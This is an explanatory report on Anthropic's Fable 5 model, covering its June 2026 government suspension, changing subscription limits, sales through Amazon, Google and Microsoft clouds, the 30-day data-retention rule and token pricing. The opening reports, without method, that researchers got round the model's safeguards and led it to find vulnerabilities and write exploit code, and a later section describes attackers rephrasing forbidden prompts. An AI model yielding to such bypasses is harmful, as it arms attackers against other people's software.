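The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but complied.

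Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and by 3:30 p.m. on July 1 Fable 5 was available again worldwide in Anthropic's apps and through its API, according to 9to5Mac. The model had been off for almost nineteen days. It returned to the cloud platforms later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

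Fable 5 was slightly less useful to programmers when it returned. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 would answer those instead.

### Days lost, and no compensation

The original offer covered fourteen days, but subscribers had Fable 5 on parts of only four, June 9 to June 12. They missed the evening of June 12 and the remaining ten days. Tech Brew rounded the time they did have to "all of three days".

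Anthropic doesn't appear to have compensated anyone for this. It apologised on June 12 and thanked users for their patience on June 30, but offered no refund or account credit either time. Subscribers could still use every other Claude model, though that was little help to anyone who had signed up just to try Fable 5.

In July, Anthropic gave a $100 credit to subscribers who held a qualifying plan on July 19, but this was not compensation for the days lost in June. People who first subscribed in July could claim it, and Max subscribers could not, even though they had lost the same days as everyone else.

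### The July extensions

On June 30 Anthropic announced a new included period from July 1 through July 7. Subscribers could now spend no more than half of their weekly limit on Fable 5, a cap that the earlier June announcement had not set. The earlier offer had also included all seat-based Enterprise plans, but Android Authority (2026) lists only those with premium seats under the new terms.

TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* criticizes the shortened offer in its title. Subscribers had used a little over three days of the original two weeks, and Anthropic was giving them one more week.

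Anthropic still planned to remove the model afterwards, and Mehta reported on July 7 that Fable 5 would leave the plans at midnight Pacific time. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, had written that Anthropic hoped to return it to standard plans when capacity allowed, but Mehta doubted this would happen soon. Sood compared the arrangement to paying for Amazon Prime Video and then having to rent the film you wanted to watch. According to the Standard-Examiner, subscribers would also have to buy at least $50 of credits at a time, two and a half times the monthly Pro fee.

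Hours before the July 7 deadline, Anthropic moved it to July 12, and on July 12 moved it again to July 19. In the text that Willison (2026) quotes, the half-limit stayed in place and Claude Code kept its higher weekly limit for another week. Sood wrote that another change before July 19 wouldn't be surprising, and one came on July 18.

| Announced | Terms for subscribers | Planned end | What happened |
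|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | No extra cost, no separate cap | June 22 | Suspended on June 12 |
| June 30 | Up to half the weekly limit | July 7 | Extended hours before the deadline |
| July 7 | Same | July 12 | Extended on the last day |
| July 12 | Same | July 19 | Ended for Pro and standard seats |
| July 18 | Up to half the weekly limit on Max and premium seats, usage credits on Pro and standard seats | None | Still in force in early December |

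Across both periods, subscribers had Fable 5 for nearly 22 days, compared with the 14 Anthropic first offered. But the cap made the July days worth less.

Suppose a subscriber used Fable 5 at an even pace and as much as the rules allowed. June provided a little over three days of full allowance. The week of July 1, at half the allowance, added about three more. If Anthropic had stopped there, the subscriber would have had less than half of what the June offer promised. The two extensions brought the total to about twelve and a half days' worth, still slightly short of fourteen. (Someone who burned through a whole week's allowance in the first three days did better than this.)

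### The half-limit rule

Under the half-limit, subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance, which covers all models, on Fable 5. The limit doesn't add an extra 50% to that allowance. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) incorrectly describes it as half of a standard allowance for Fable 5.

Suppose a subscriber's weekly allowance covers 100 coding tasks with Opus 4.8, and each task uses twice as much of the allowance with Fable 5. Half the allowance then covers 25 tasks with Fable 5. The table shows how a week might go.

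| What the subscriber does | Fable 5 tasks | Opus 4.8 tasks | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only Opus | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Uses Fable 5 up to the cap, then Opus | 25 | 50 | 100% |
| Does 80 tasks with Opus, then uses Fable 5 | 10 | 80 | 100% |
| Uses only Fable 5 | 25 | 0 | 50% |

In the third row, the subscriber never reaches the Fable cap because Opus has already used 80% of the allowance, leaving only 20%. A subscriber who wants as much Fable 5 as possible is therefore better off using it early in the week.

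In the last row, the subscriber has half the allowance left but can't use it on Fable 5. They can either switch to another model or pay with usage credits. Five more tasks like the 100-step bug fix, which costs $10.82 with caching, would cost $54.10 in credits with Fable 5 and nothing beyond the subscription with Opus 4.8.

The Claude Code promotion temporarily raised the weekly limit. If Anthropic calculated Fable 5's half from the raised limit, a subscriber working in Claude Code could use the equivalent of 75% of a normal week's limit on Fable 5, or 37 tasks instead of 25.

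### The settlement of July 20

Under the terms Anthropic announced on July 18, Fable 5 became a standard part of Max plans and of premium seats on Team and seat-based Enterprise plans from July 20, with the half-limit still in place. From then on, Pro subscribers and users with standard seats needed credits to use it.

To ease the change, Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and Team customers got $100 for each standard seat, up to $2,500 per organisation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Because of the cap, a team with 50 standard seats got only $50 a seat. Standard seats on Enterprise plans did not qualify for the credit.

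Subscribers had to claim the credit by August 2, and on a Team plan only an owner could do so. They could spend it on any Claude model, but whatever remained on September 17 expired. Claiming it also turned on usage credits for the account. After that, a customer who had set up automatic top-ups would go from free credits to paid ones without a separate message.

A hundred dollars is five months of Pro fees, and it would have paid for 250 of the lawyer's first questions. With a coding agent, it would have covered only nine of the 100-step jobs, or Willison's one long session on launch day with 74 cents to spare. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* predicts that the money "probably won't last long" and that Pro subscribers would then effectively lose access. That was true of Pro subscribers who used agents and couldn't justify API prices, but people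 who asked Fable 5 an occasional hard question could keep using it for a few dollars a month.

The Decoder also expected subscribers to lose a third of their regular limits on July 20, when the Claude Code promotion was due to end. Going from 150% of the normal limit back to 100% is a cut of a third, but Anthropic extended the promotion through August 31, so the cut didn't come in July. When it was due, it applied only to Claude Code.

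### Why Anthropic kept extending access

Anthropic says it made the changes because it couldn't predict demand and was adding computing capacity in stages. In July, according to Android Authority, it said interest had been even higher than it expected. It said it had widened access as capacity came online because opening everything at once might have given users a poor experience, and it acknowledged that the changes had been frustrating.

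Willison gives more weight to competition. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. On July 12 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that the company was temporarily dropping the five-hour limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. Willison wrote that day that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access", and urged Anthropic to keep Fable in its plans permanently.

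Six days later Anthropic made Fable 5 permanent for Max. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent the Chinese model Kimi 3, had made removing it untenable. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that lacked Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also thought competition was the likely reason, and said GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the cost.

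Willison doesn't dispute that a shortage of computing power led to the original plan. The disagreement is about what changed in July. The extensions don't settle it, because Anthropic had said on June 9 that it would extend the window if it could.

Anthropic seems to have still been short of capacity when it set the terms of the settlement. It kept the half-limit and left Fable 5 out of the $20 Pro plan, even though OpenAI had just loosened the limits on its own cheaper Plus plan. If Anthropic had been worried only about losing customers, it would have had good reason to include Pro.

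The timing fits Willison's account better. On the morning of July 7, Anthropic still planned to remove Fable 5 from every subscription that night, but eleven days later it made the model a standard part of Max. Anthropic published no figures for the capacity it added in between, so outsiders can't check whether new chips explain the reversal. Willison also gives no figures for the customers Anthropic was losing.

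Capacity also depends partly on choice, because a company can serve more customers by using fewer chips to train new models. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to do that. A strong competitor makes that trade more attractive, even without new hardware. Most plausibly, limited capacity determined how much subscribers could use Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol made Anthropic decide sooner than it had planned.

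In June, Fast Company Middle East had suggested a different explanation, that the planned removal was part of a general move away from flat-rate AI. It noted that Google and Microsoft's GitHub had also recently tightened their usage limits. The terms settled in July bore this out for Pro subscribers, who now pay for Fable by the token, but anyone paying $100 a month or more kept the flat rate.

### Subscription terms at the end of November 2026

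Later Fable models kept the July arrangement. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Max subscribers saw a notice that they could spend up to half their allowance on it, while Pro subscribers again had to use credits. Notebookcheck found the 50% figure in Anthropic's help centre but not in its announcement or on its pricing page. Neither Fable 5.1 nor Fable 5.2 came with a new $100 credit. All three models remain available to subscribers under the same rules.

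The main change since then has been to the Max plans. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra on October 30. The prices stayed at $100 and $200 a month, and the weekly limits didn't change. Ultra subscribers with verified accounts no longer have a five-hour limit, so they can use a week's allowance in one long stretch. Newer accounts may have to wait for verification.

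The old name "20x" made the $200 plan sound bigger than it was, because it referred only to the five-hour limit. Ultra's weekly limit is 10 times Pro's. The table combines the limits Anthropic listed on November 25 with the monthly prices given earlier. Anthropic doesn't list weekly limits for Team seats as a multiple of Pro's.

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly limit (Pro = 1) | Fable models |
|---|---|---|---|
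| Free | $0 | Limited | Not available |
| Pro | $20 | 1 | Usage credits |
| Max | $100 | 5 | Up to half the weekly limit |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 | Up to half the weekly limit |
| Team, standard seat | $25 | Not listed | Usage credits |
| Team, premium seat | $125 | Not listed | Up to half the weekly limit |

On the older seat-based Enterprise plans, as on Team, premium seats include Fable and standard seats require credits, if the organisation has enabled them. Consumption-based Enterprise customers pay API rates, as they have since June. Fable 5.2 is off at first on Enterprise plans. Seven days after launch, Anthropic turns it on for everyone who already has access to another Fable model, unless an administrator opts out first.

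Ultra costs twice as much as Max and includes twice as much Fable each week, so there is no bulk discount, but upgrading does remove the five-hour limit. Both plans now include monthly API credits equal to their subscription fees, $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, so a developer who would have spent that much on the API anyway gets the rest of the plan for free.

Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes the Fable cap as a separate weekly limit alongside the one for all models. Anthropic also reserves the right to limit use in other ways when capacity is short. For a limited time after the launch of Fable 5.2, it is giving subscribers on eligible paid plans extra Fable usage.

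A Pro subscriber who wants Fable can buy credits or pay $80 a month more for Max. $80 of credits covers about seventeen of the 100-step coding jobs at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with seven at Fable 5's July prices. Someone who needs fewer than about seventeen a month, and rarely uses up their Opus allowance, will spend less by staying on Pro.

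## How was Fable 5 sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft began selling Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released it. None of them advertised a lower price per token than Anthropic's, so companies bought it there for the billing, the security controls and the contracts. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule weakened the case for buying through a cloud provider, because many companies had chosen one so that the maker of the model would never see their data.

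### Why companies buy models through a cloud provider

Before a large company can use software from a new supplier, it usually has to negotiate a contract, review the supplier's security and arrange payment. A company that already runs its systems on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud has done most of that work, and it pays for the model through its existing cloud bill. Many companies have also agreed to spend a minimum amount with their cloud provider in return for a discount, and buying a model there can help them reach that minimum.

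Access controls are another reason. On Google Cloud, requests to Claude follow the same access policies, network restrictions and logging as the customer's other services, according to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*. An administrator can use the system that already controls who can open the customer database to control who can use the model. Microsoft's Steve Sweetman makes the same pitch in a post quoted by Verdict, listing the "authentication, billing, networking, governance, and data controls their teams already trust".

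Some companies also need to control where a model processes their data. Anthropic's own API let customers keep requests inside the United States for 10% more, but that didn't help a German insurer that had to keep them inside the European Union. In June, Amazon could keep requests there.

### Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS

AWS sells Fable 5 through two services. AWS runs one of them, Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many companies. Anthropic runs the other, Claude Platform on AWS, but customers sign in with their AWS accounts and pay through their AWS bills. AWS (2026) describes Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic's "native" platform, while Bedrock adds AWS's own tools, such as Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs.

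On June 9, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Claude Platform on AWS covered North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. AWS gave Bedrock accounts access gradually, based partly on their existing usage, so some customers had to wait or contact AWS support.

Customers in other places could still reach the model because Bedrock can pass requests from one region to another. According to the June version of AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, a company in Frankfurt could keep its requests within Europe or let AWS route them worldwide. By November, the card listed only global routing for Frankfurt and every other European region, including Stockholm. Customers in the United States could still keep requests inside the country. The card gives no reason for the change, which left the German insurer unable to keep its Fable 5 requests in Europe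 on Bedrock.

Amazon Bedrock sold Fable 5 only in its standard tier. Customers couldn't pay extra for faster responses, pay less for work that could wait, or reserve capacity for a fixed term, as they can with some other models. Fable 5 on Bedrock also didn't work with two common interfaces that OpenAI designed, so software written for those needed changes.

AWS's launch post says harmful prompts go to Opus 4.8 at Opus prices, which could mislead developers into thinking Bedrock makes the switch automatically. The model card tells developers to handle refusals in their own software.

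### Google Cloud

Google's service for building software with AI models was called Vertex AI until April 22, 2026, when Google made it part of a larger product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the new wording for "Claude on Vertex AI" as Claude "available on Agent Platform". Fable 5 on Vertex AI and Fable 5 on Agent Platform are therefore the same offering.

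Google added Fable 5 to Model Garden, the platform's catalogue of models, on June 9, and Google Cloud described the model as generally available. In October, LLMReference's *Claude Fable 5 on GCP Vertex AI*, a third-party price list that still uses the platform's old name, showed the same prices as Anthropic's, including for cache reads and five-minute cache writes.

Google Cloud now offers Claude in two ways, much as Amazon does. Google manages one version and processes the data within its own cloud. Anthropic manages the other, which has the features of Anthropic's own platform but lets customers sign in and pay through Google. The Google-managed version presumably lacks some of those features.

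### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sold Fable 5 through Foundry, its platform for building AI software, at Anthropic's price. It also put the model in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant.

Anthropic, not Microsoft, appears to have hosted the model at launch. Microsoft's June documentation labels Fable 5 a preview and lists Claude as a non-Microsoft product, which customers subscribe to through Azure's marketplace. At the end of June, Microsoft began offering some Claude models on its own Azure servers. It kept the earlier arrangement, renamed from "Foundry Preview" to "hosted on Anthropic", for models and features not yet available there, according to Verdict.

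A new Foundry customer couldn't necessarily use Fable 5 at all. The documentation from Microsoft gives pay-as-you-go customers a default limit of zero requests and zero tokens per minute, so they had to apply for a higher limit before sending their first prompt. For Opus 4.8 the default was 40 requests and 40,000 tokens per minute. (Even that would have been too low for the earlier example request, which has 200,000 tokens of input.)

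The same documentation lists four Claude APIs that work in Foundry, and batch processing isn't one of them. Foundry customers therefore probably couldn't get Anthropic's half-price batch rate and would have paid $3.00 for the example request even if they could wait overnight for the result.

The table compares the four routes at launch. The listed prices are per million input and output tokens and match Anthropic's own. AWS gave no price in its launch posts and referred customers to a separate price page.

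| Route | Opened | Locations in June | Price | Limits and missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | June 9 | Northern Virginia and Stockholm, with US, European or global routing | Not in launch post | Standard tier only, no OpenAI-style interfaces |
| Claude Platform on AWS | June 9 | North and South America, Europe, Asia Pacific | Not in launch post | No Bedrock tools such as Guardrails |
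| Google Cloud | June 9 | Not in launch notice | $10, $50 | Probably some features of Anthropic's platform |
| Microsoft Foundry | June 9, as a preview | East US 2 and Sweden Central | $10, $50 | Default limit of zero, no batch API listed |

### The 30-day retention rule

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, which mean nobody stores their prompts or the model's answers after a request is finished. Anthropic would not extend those agreements to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because its 30-day retention rule covered all traffic, including requests made through cloud providers. Pro and Max subscribers saw no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

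Bedrock customers were affected the most. With earlier models, their data had stayed inside AWS and the companies that made the models never saw it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) says Bedrock got through procurement and legal review because of that guarantee. To use Fable 5, customers had to switch on a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic.

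AWS published two announcements on the same day that contradicted each other about whether customer data stays within AWS. In the shorter one, AWS said that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". In the longer one, it warned that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", which was correct for Fable 5.

Customers couldn't lose zero retention just by calling Fable 5. If an account didn't allow retention, AWS blocked the request and returned an error. Older Claude models kept their existing terms. A company could also keep its Fable 5 work separate from everything else by turning on retention for a single workspace on Anthropic's API or a single project on Bedrock. In Foundry, it needed a separate Azure subscription.

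Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks can't be seen in any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question, and the pattern appears only when a system compares them. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests.

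Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. By default, none of its staff can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can look at a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each review goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged data can be kept for up to two years, according to Babu, reporting for Reuters.

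Customers objected to a new company holding their data, though they mostly didn't dispute that retention could catch attackers. Anthropic became what privacy lawyers call a sub-processor, so a regulated business had to amend contracts and update its list of suppliers before it could send Fable 5 any customer data. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had the contract with AWS that US law requires for health records, but none with Anthropic. Another, in Germany, called the retention rule a "deal breaker". These anonymous Reddit comments can't show how many companies agreed, but Anthropic later acknowledged that many of its customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult.

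Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that without the old guarantee Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". That was harsh, since Bedrock still offered AWS's billing, access controls and routing. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European companies' retained data from Anthropic. Those companies had already accepted some of that risk by using AWS, which is also American, but now there were 30 days of stored prompts that authorities could demand.

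His complaint about the launch itself is harder to answer, because AWS introduced the data-sharing setting at the same time as the model, without warning security teams. A developer with the right permissions could turn it on with one command. AWS logged one way of doing this under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so an alarm watching Bedrock could miss it. Companies could block data sharing across their organisation, but AWS had mentioned this only in a subsection of its documentation. It later published advice on keeping Fable 5 in separate projects.

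Google had at least given a hint on June 2, a week before the launch, when it updated its zero-retention documentation to cover the logging of requests to models such as Claude Mythos.

### Microsoft's own employees

Microsoft was one of the companies that hesitated. On June 10, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Fable 5 was missing from the internal version of GitHub Copilot, although Microsoft was already selling it to Copilot and Foundry customers. Employees could still use every other Claude model because those came with zero data retention.

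Microsoft told its staff that its lawyers were looking at the new terms, according to Babu's summary of the report. They were worried about customer data and confidential information. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

The report describes the situation one day after the launch, when Microsoft's lawyers were still deciding whether employees could use Fable 5, so it doesn't show that Microsoft rejected the terms. Microsoft was reselling the model and presumably knew the terms better than most buyers. If its lawyers needed time to decide, a bank's or a hospital's lawyers would have needed it too.

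### The June suspension on the clouds

The government order of June 12 reached cloud customers through Anthropic. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", so customers using European regions lost access too. Reuters reported the request the same day in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

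Bedrock customers who had turned on data sharing for a whole account to try Fable 5 still had it on after the suspension. InfoQ advised them to restore zero retention.

On June 29, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was moving from preview to general availability, even though Fable 5 was still switched off. Virtualization Review noted the contrast in *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

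On June 30, Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 on the clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a response from the model on Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on July 1 (2:50 a.m. in New York). Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own apps and API by that afternoon, so Bedrock may have restored it first.

Fable 5 wasn't fully working on Amazon Bedrock yet. From Northern Virginia, Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, could reach the model through US routing, but global routing returned a server error three times in a row. Mantle, a newer Bedrock interface, couldn't find the model. From Tokyo, Bedrock rejected the request because of the retention setting. Classmethod couldn't identify the cause, but AWS applies that setting separately in each region, so the test account probably had data sharing turned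 on only in the United States.

AWS now listed the model in five regions instead of two. Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo were new, and Stockholm was missing.

Google and Microsoft don't appear to have announced when they restored access. Google didn't mention the suspension or the return in its release notes from June 9 to July 6. In a forum post about Claude Sonnet 5, which came out on June 30, Google Cloud wrote that Fable 5 would "be returning soon".

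### Covered Models and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic now calls models that require 30-day retention Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. It gives June 9 as the date for Fable 5, so the rule has applied from the start. Customers heard more about the name in September, when AWS (2026) used it in announcing Fable 5.1.

On September 1, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to address the main objection. It lets a company store the 30 days of data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the traffic for signs of misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

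According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. The system covers Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, as well as Anthropic's own products. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, and the price of the model stays the same.

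The customer's cloud provider does charge for storing and moving the data, but the charge should be very small for text. The 100-step coding job described earlier would produce roughly 23 megabytes if the system saved every request in full, and cloud storage typically costs a few cents per gigabyte per month.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports Anthropic's view that the protection can be equivalent to zero retention. Anthropic doesn't hold the data under this system, but the data is still stored, so a company whose rules forbid storing prompts anywhere would still have a problem. For most of the others, including the banks, the new system resolves the complaint about having one more company hold their data. It also suggests that Anthropic's security argument only ever required its systems to be able to examine 30 days of data together, wherever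 the data was stored.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on 5.2, for their own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts those customers, though others can apply. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request, and it can withdraw the offer. Everyone else remains under the 30-day rule.

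Data retention on the clouds had also become less intrusive by October. Under Anthropic's policy at that time, retained data stayed in AWS for Bedrock customers and in Google Cloud for Agent Platform customers. Bedrock now requires the setting "aws_review" instead of "provider_data_share", which suggests that AWS reviews the data. These changes restore much of what Bedrock customers lost in June, and they don't depend on the new safeguards. Anthropic still holds the data for customers of Claude Platform on AWS, as it does for direct customers of its API.

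Fable 5.2 has been on sale from Anthropic and through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry since November. Google Cloud made it generally available on November 9, with a fast mode. Companies whose software uses the original Fable 5 don't have to move yet, because AWS has promised to keep it on Bedrock until at least June 9, 2027.

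## Why did Fable 5 cost more than earlier models?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained why it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, and it hasn't published what either model costs to run. Fable 5 probably takes more computing time per token, which would raise the lowest price Anthropic could charge without losing money. Anthropic seems to have set the rest of the price by judging what customers would pay. A chip shortage explains the limits on subscribers better than it explains the price per token.

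### What Anthropic said

Anthropic announced the price in its launch post and compared it with the price of Mythos Preview, but didn't explain either price. It mentioned capacity twice in the post, both times when discussing subscriptions. API customers, who paid the token price, had full access from the first day.

Euronews came closest to reporting a reason. Davies (2026) writes in *Is Anthropic's Fable 5 worth the price?* that Fable "requires more compute and tokens as it can exercise more complex tasks", and attributes this to Anthropic. The article gives no supporting quotation or named speaker, so the sentence may only paraphrase Anthropic's launch material about long tasks. Amol Avasare spoke on the record about limited capacity, but he was explaining why Fable 5 would be removed from subscriptions.

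If a model uses more compute per token, each token takes more chip time and costs more to produce, which could justify a higher price.

Customers already pay for every extra token, so using more tokens per task wouldn't justify a higher price per token. The claim that Fable 5 uses more tokens per task also conflicts with Anthropic's statement about token efficiency, and Cursor's June tests found almost no difference in token use at the default effort setting.

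A capacity shortage is a separate problem from high running costs, because Anthropic could have run short of chips in June even if Fable 5 had cost no more to run than Opus 4.8.

### How serving cost arises

The cost of serving each token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If the hardware costs *H* dollars an hour and produces *r* tokens a second, a million tokens cost 1,000,000 × *H* / (3,600 × *r*) dollars.

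Suppose a group of chips costs $100 an hour, including power and the building, and produces 2,000 tokens a second. (The numbers here are illustrative, not Anthropic's.) That makes 7.2 million tokens an hour, at about $13.90 per million. A model that runs at half the speed on the same chips costs twice as much, about $27.80 per million.

The speed depends partly on how many customers share the chips. A model usually generates one token at a time for each customer. Each time, the chips have to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. One reading can serve many customers at once, so providers process their requests in batches. The chips also have to read each customer's own conversation, and that work can't be shared.

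Suppose each round takes 15 milliseconds to read the model and an eighth of a millisecond to read each conversation. With 40 customers, a round takes 20 milliseconds and produces 40 tokens, which gives the 2,000 tokens a second above. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Time per round | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens |
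|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 ms | 2,000 | 50 | $13.89 |
| Model takes twice as long to read | 35 ms | 1,143 | 29 | $24.31 |
| Conversations four times as long | 35 ms | 1,143 | 29 | $24.31 |
| 10 customers instead of 40 | 16.25 ms | 615 | 62 | $45.14 |

The last row shows why fast responses are expensive. Each customer gets tokens 23% faster, but the cost per token more than triples. Real systems can also gain speed in other ways, such as spreading a model over more chips. They also have to fit the model and all the conversations into limited memory, so a larger model leaves less room for conversations and fewer customers can share the chips.

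Idle time also adds to the cost, because the hardware costs the same when it isn't being used. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumes that Anthropic uses 60% of its capacity, which would raise the $13.89 in the example to $23.15.

Anthropic's price list follows these costs only loosely. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) attributes the gap between input and output prices to "physics rather than a margin choice". Physics does explain why output is priced higher, since a model can read the tokens of a prompt together but has to write an answer one token at a time. It doesn't explain why Anthropic charges exactly five times as much for output as for input on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, because the real cost ratio must vary with the model, the length of the conversation and how busy the chips are.

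Long prompts make each output token more expensive to produce, but Anthropic charges the same rate for Fable 5 at any prompt length. Google's price doubles above 200,000 tokens, according to Pricing Innovation's *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing*, a newsletter article about the launch.

The token price also has to help pay for training. Training costs the same however many tokens Anthropic later sells, so it isn't part of the cost of serving one more request.

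### How large is the model?

A larger model would be the simplest reason for a higher serving cost, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Willison thought on launch day that Fable 5 was large, "maybe the largest yet from any vendor", based on its slow speed, high price and broad knowledge.

Willison tested Fable 5's knowledge by asking it and Opus 4.8, without web search, to list Willison's open-source projects with dates. Opus 4.8 responded that it had no reliable list and named four well-known projects. Fable 5 corrected a typo in Willison's name and listed well over a dozen projects, most with a year and some with a month. A model with more parameters can store more of these obscure facts.

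In the same test, however, GPT-5.5 listed even more projects than Fable 5, at half the input price and 60% of the output price. Unless GPT-5.5 is also very large and OpenAI accepts a smaller margin on it, a model's price can't closely track its knowledge. Opus 4.8 may also have left out projects it could have named, since its answer began with a warning about "fabricated entries".

Willison's other clues are also limited. Price can't be evidence of the model's size here, because size is supposed to explain the price. Speed is more useful, but it also depends on how many customers share the chips, and Anthropic expected heavy demand that day.

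A comparison with Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July at half Fable 5's price, supports the same conclusion as Willison's test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts and more likely to make them up. The article also says Anthropic is building larger and slower models while other labs pursue speed and lower costs.

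Fable 5 might not need much more compute per token than Opus 4.8, even if it has far more parameters. A model's knowledge depends mostly on its total size, but many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and compute depends on the parameters used. Willison's knowledge test is therefore evidence of Fable 5's total size, and the model's slow responses are better evidence of what it costs to run.

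### Why was Mythos Preview so much more expensive?

In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to users of Mythos Preview. Its price per token was 60% lower than what they had paid for Mythos Preview since April. Anthropic told them to expect a model "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases".

If both prices followed serving costs, the cost per token fell by 60% in two months. That could have happened if Mythos 5 is a smaller model or Anthropic found a more efficient way to run it. Mythos Preview also had few customers, and a model with few customers is expensive to serve because fewer people share the chips. In the illustrative table, cutting the number of customers from 40 to 10 more than tripled the cost.

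It's also possible that the price of Mythos Preview had little to do with cost. Anthropic sold it to companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Apple, which could save a lot of money by finding a serious vulnerability before an attacker did. They would probably have paid almost any price per token. A high price would also have discouraged them from using scarce chips on routine work.

Other prices are hard to explain by running costs alone. In June, Opus 4.1 was still priced higher than Fable 5, although it was older and less capable. Mythos 5 had the same price as Fable 5, even though Fable 5 has extra classifiers that must take some computing time. Fable 5's prices for input, output and caching were also exactly double those of Opus 4.8, and running costs alone would be unlikely to produce such a round ratio.

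### Did Anthropic use the price to ration capacity?

Pricing Innovation argues that Anthropic was using price to manage demand because it didn't have enough chips. Software companies are used to renting as much computing power as they need, so their unit costs normally fall as they grow. In a shortage, a higher price leads some customers to use less.

Anthropic did have a shortage of computing capacity. It usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Much of the capacity it had in June 2026 therefore came from orders placed around the first half of 2025. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and few companies would have ordered enough chips for that growth.

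Anthropic was adding computing capacity quickly by the time Fable 5 launched. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists recent agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, plus access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, about two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter.

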